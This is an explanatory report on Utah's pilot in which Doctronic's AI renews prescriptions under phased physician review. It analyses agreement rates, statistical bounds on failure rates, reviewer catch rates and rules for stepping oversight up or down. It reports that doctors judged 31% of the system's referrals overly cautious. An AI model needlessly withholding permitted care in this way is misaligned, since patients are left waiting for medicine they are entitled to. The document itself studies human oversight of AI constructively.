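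Patients prove their identity and photograph the label on their medicine. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases.

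| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Doctors' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | In the loop |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | Later review |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Later review of a sample |

Some published accounts give different numbers. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 decisions for each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a review of 10% of cases, which would be much looser.

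Doctronic had little direct evidence about renewals when it applied. Its proposal cited a study, co-written by its founders, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. But treating a new complaint requires a different judgement from renewing a pill the patient has taken for six years, so it made sense to begin by having doctors approve every renewal.

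### The first five months

The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed the cases the first had questioned. At least one of the two doctors agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals, Fierce Healthcare reported. Doctors judged 31% of the system's referrals to be overly cautious.

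Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewal for about 72, including about two that neither doctor accepted. It passed the other 28 to a doctor, about nine of them unnecessarily.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, although the state has since started an independent review. The 97% agreement rate is also biased upward, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send a second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved.

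*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but two doctors reading the same patient's answers can both miss a problem the patient didn't mention. The American College of Physicians (2026) told the board that agreement rates alone don't show that the system would be safe without a doctor. It wants independent evidence on whether the system misses significant problems and whether it does worse for some groups of patients.

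About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement between the system and a doctor as "minor-to-moderate" at worst, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

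In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The board had learned of the pilot only after it began. Its members argued that every renewal requires reassessing the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who miss this review could stay on outdated treatment for years.

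The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) states that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that Doctronic would have to demonstrate safety before each new phase, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. This was a good answer about the first phase, but the board's objection matters most for the later phases, when patients could receive a drug before any doctor has considered their case. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group.

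In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. But Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after the launch.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake in a share p of cases, and that each case is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no mistakes in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

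(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3 ÷ n. A system with a higher failure rate would complete n cases without a failure less than one time in twenty.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
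| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

Even if Utah's pilot produced no dangerous renewals in its first two phases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 420. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 renewals a year would make about 240 dangerous ones. The third phase would add evidence slowly, because doctors reviewing 10% of 10,000 renewals a month would need 25 years to review 300,000.

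An organisation should therefore decide how low the failure rate has to be, then work out how many cases it needs. In the earlier benefits example, the caseworker's approval stopped being worth its cost once the software made fewer than one error in 600 refusals. That agency would need about 1,800 cases without an error. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner can kill, so it would require far more cases.

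The organisation also has to define a failure before it starts counting, because the same pilot could pass or fail depending on which definition officials chose afterwards. About 3% of the time, Doctronic's system recommended a renewal that neither doctor accepted, but there were no reports of serious harm to patients in the early months.

Even a good system will sometimes fail. After one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the trial needs about 400 cases instead of 250 to bring it below 1.2%. The organisation should set this rule in advance too. If it can keep extending the trial until the results look good, its chance of approving a bad system will exceed 5%.

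### What can invalidate the count

A clean record applies only to the version of the software that produced it. Doctronic's agreed plan includes regular updates and training on clinical outcomes. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications, since doctors had found it overly cautious. The new version would renew prescriptions that the old one passed to a doctor, and the old version's record contains no such renewals. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which companies significantly change an accepted system with less scrutiny than it first received.

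The count doesn't have to restart after every update. Engineers can run the new version on stored cases and have doctors examine every decision that changes. Doctors can then approve the kinds of decisions that changed until the new version has its own record.

New patients and new drugs cause a similar problem. Across 190 drugs, 250 patients average little more than one per drug, and 1,250 average fewer than seven. If 20 patients take one blood thinner and all their renewals go well, the upper bound on the failure rate for that drug is still about 14%. An organisation should keep separate counts for its riskiest groups and start a new count when it adds a drug.

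Several renewals for one patient aren't independent cases either. If the system overlooks a patient's kidney disease, it may wrongly renew three drugs at once. Doctronic reports that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription, so the agreement is right to count patients rather than renewals.

The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only a fraction c of failures, n clean cases show only that the failure rate p is below about 3 ÷ (c × n). With a catch rate of 60%, 250 clean cases give an upper bound of 2% instead of 1.2%. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the bound would be almost 9%. Teams can estimate c by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

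For errors that the reviewer cannot see, c is zero and no number of clean cases would help. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but not that a blood test last month found failing kidneys. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to each patient's medical record, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share it or to have a free video visit. It argued that many patients have no regular doctor, and that conventional renewals often go through without a full record. These are good reasons not to exclude patients, but doctors still won't be able to see some of the system's mistakes. The state could find some of them by checking a sample of patients' full records a few months later.

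### Conditions for moving on and for going back

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including the share of requests the system approves, how often it agrees with doctors and, later, patients' satisfaction. It doesn't specify what results would allow the pilot to move to the next phase. Some of these are poor measures of safety, because a careless system could approve nearly every request and still satisfy patients.

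Nor does the agreement specify a result that would restore doctors' approval. The state can amend the plan or end the pilot at any time, but officials may hesitate to cancel a well-publicised programme over a moderate problem. They would find it easier to take a smaller step back that everyone had agreed on beforehand. A renewal service could use conditions like these, with illustrative numbers:

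| Stage | Move on if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every renewal | There are no dangerous recommendations for 1,000 patients, and doctors catch at least 80% of planted errors | A dangerous renewal gets past a doctor: pause renewals of that drug |
| Same-day review of every renewal | There are no dangerous renewals for another 4,000 patients, and the catch rate stays at 80% | One dangerous renewal: restore approval for that drug. Two in a month: restore it for all drugs |
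| Review of a sample | This is the last stage | As above. Also restore same-day review after a major update, or if the share of requests approved changes by more than five percentage points |

With a catch rate of 80%, these counts would put the upper bound just under 0.4% after the first stage and just under 0.08% after the second, as long as the software stayed the same. A doctor who reviews a case on the same day may be able to stop a renewal before the patient collects it, whereas by the time of a monthly review the patient may have finished a 30-day supply of the wrong drug.

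A small sample can easily miss a new fault. Suppose the service handles 2,000 renewals a month and an update makes 1% of them dangerous, putting about 20 patients a month at risk. A 5% sample would contain 100 renewals, with a 37% chance that none were dangerous. If the reviewing doctors catch 80% of errors, the chance of missing the fault that month rises to 45%. The service should therefore review more cases after an update and more of the riskiest drugs, while keeping part of the sample random so that it can still estimate the overall failure rate.

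### What has to remain

*People who can still do the work.* Doctors who only check the software's answers may get worse at reaching their own, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. Doctronic's doctors also treat patients by video, so they will probably keep their skills. A benefits agency that had dismissed all its caseworkers would have nobody who could take over. Any staff who are kept on should decide some cases from the beginning, without seeing the software's answer.

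A service that stops requiring a doctor's approval needs a workable way to restore it. If the service handles 12,000 renewals a month and each takes a doctor five minutes, restoring approval would take 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time doctors. A company that has kept only two would have to stop most renewals, and patients could run out of medicine. As a fallback, pharmacists in Utah can dispense one emergency refill of many drugs, often for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. The service should test its plan for restoring approval by switching the software off for a day.

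*A route of appeal.* Doctronic's patients can ask for a doctor at any point and can complain to the state, and pharmacists can send a doubtful renewal to a doctor. This helps when the system wrongly withholds a drug, but a patient who receives a drug she should have stopped taking has no reason to complain. The doctor who first prescribed it might notice, though Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that Doctronic leaves patients to tell their doctors about renewals. An automatic message to that doctor would be a simple extra check.

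Doctronic should name a senior person who can halt the system and who must explain a harmful renewal to the patient. The agreement makes the company responsible for monitoring its system and leaves patients free to sue. Yet Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The agreement also allows the named prescriber to be a doctor who never deals with the patient, and protects that doctor from some disciplinary action. That is fair to the doctor, but the person named on the prescription may not have made the decision.

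### Who should approve each step

A company saves money when it removes its reviewers, so neither the company nor the doctors it pays should decide when that is safe. In Utah, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division oversee the pilot, while the medical board only advises. In July The Philadelphia Inquirer described the overseers as five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. The state says it has no stake in the result and that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch. But the office may find it hard to declare a pioneering pilot a failure after choosing and announcing it.

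The medical board has the clinical knowledge, but its members belong to a profession that could lose work to the software. A permanent veto might let them keep doctors in the loop regardless of the evidence. It would be better for the board and the state to agree on the pass marks before anyone sees the results. An independent evaluator would then measure the results, and the licensing authority would decide whether to move to the next stage and would publish its reasons.

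Utah has begun to add some of these safeguards. In October 2026 it approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One system will write initial prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The new programme includes outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

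Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law on clinical AI that the state published in November. Under the draft, a review is "meaningful" only if a licensed professional evaluates the particular result for the particular patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, Doctronic's second phase would have no meaningful review, even though a doctor would eventually look at every renewal. The move from the first phase to the second needs the most careful approval, because patients can then receive a drug that no doctor has agreed to.

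Returning to an earlier stage should need much less agreement than moving to the next one. The company, the evaluator and the licensing authority should each be able to restore the requirement for a doctor's approval immediately and alone. An unnecessary return may delay patients' medicine, which can also do harm, so the licensing authority should review the decision within days. It should let the software resume working without that approval only when someone has found the cause of the problem and tested the repair.
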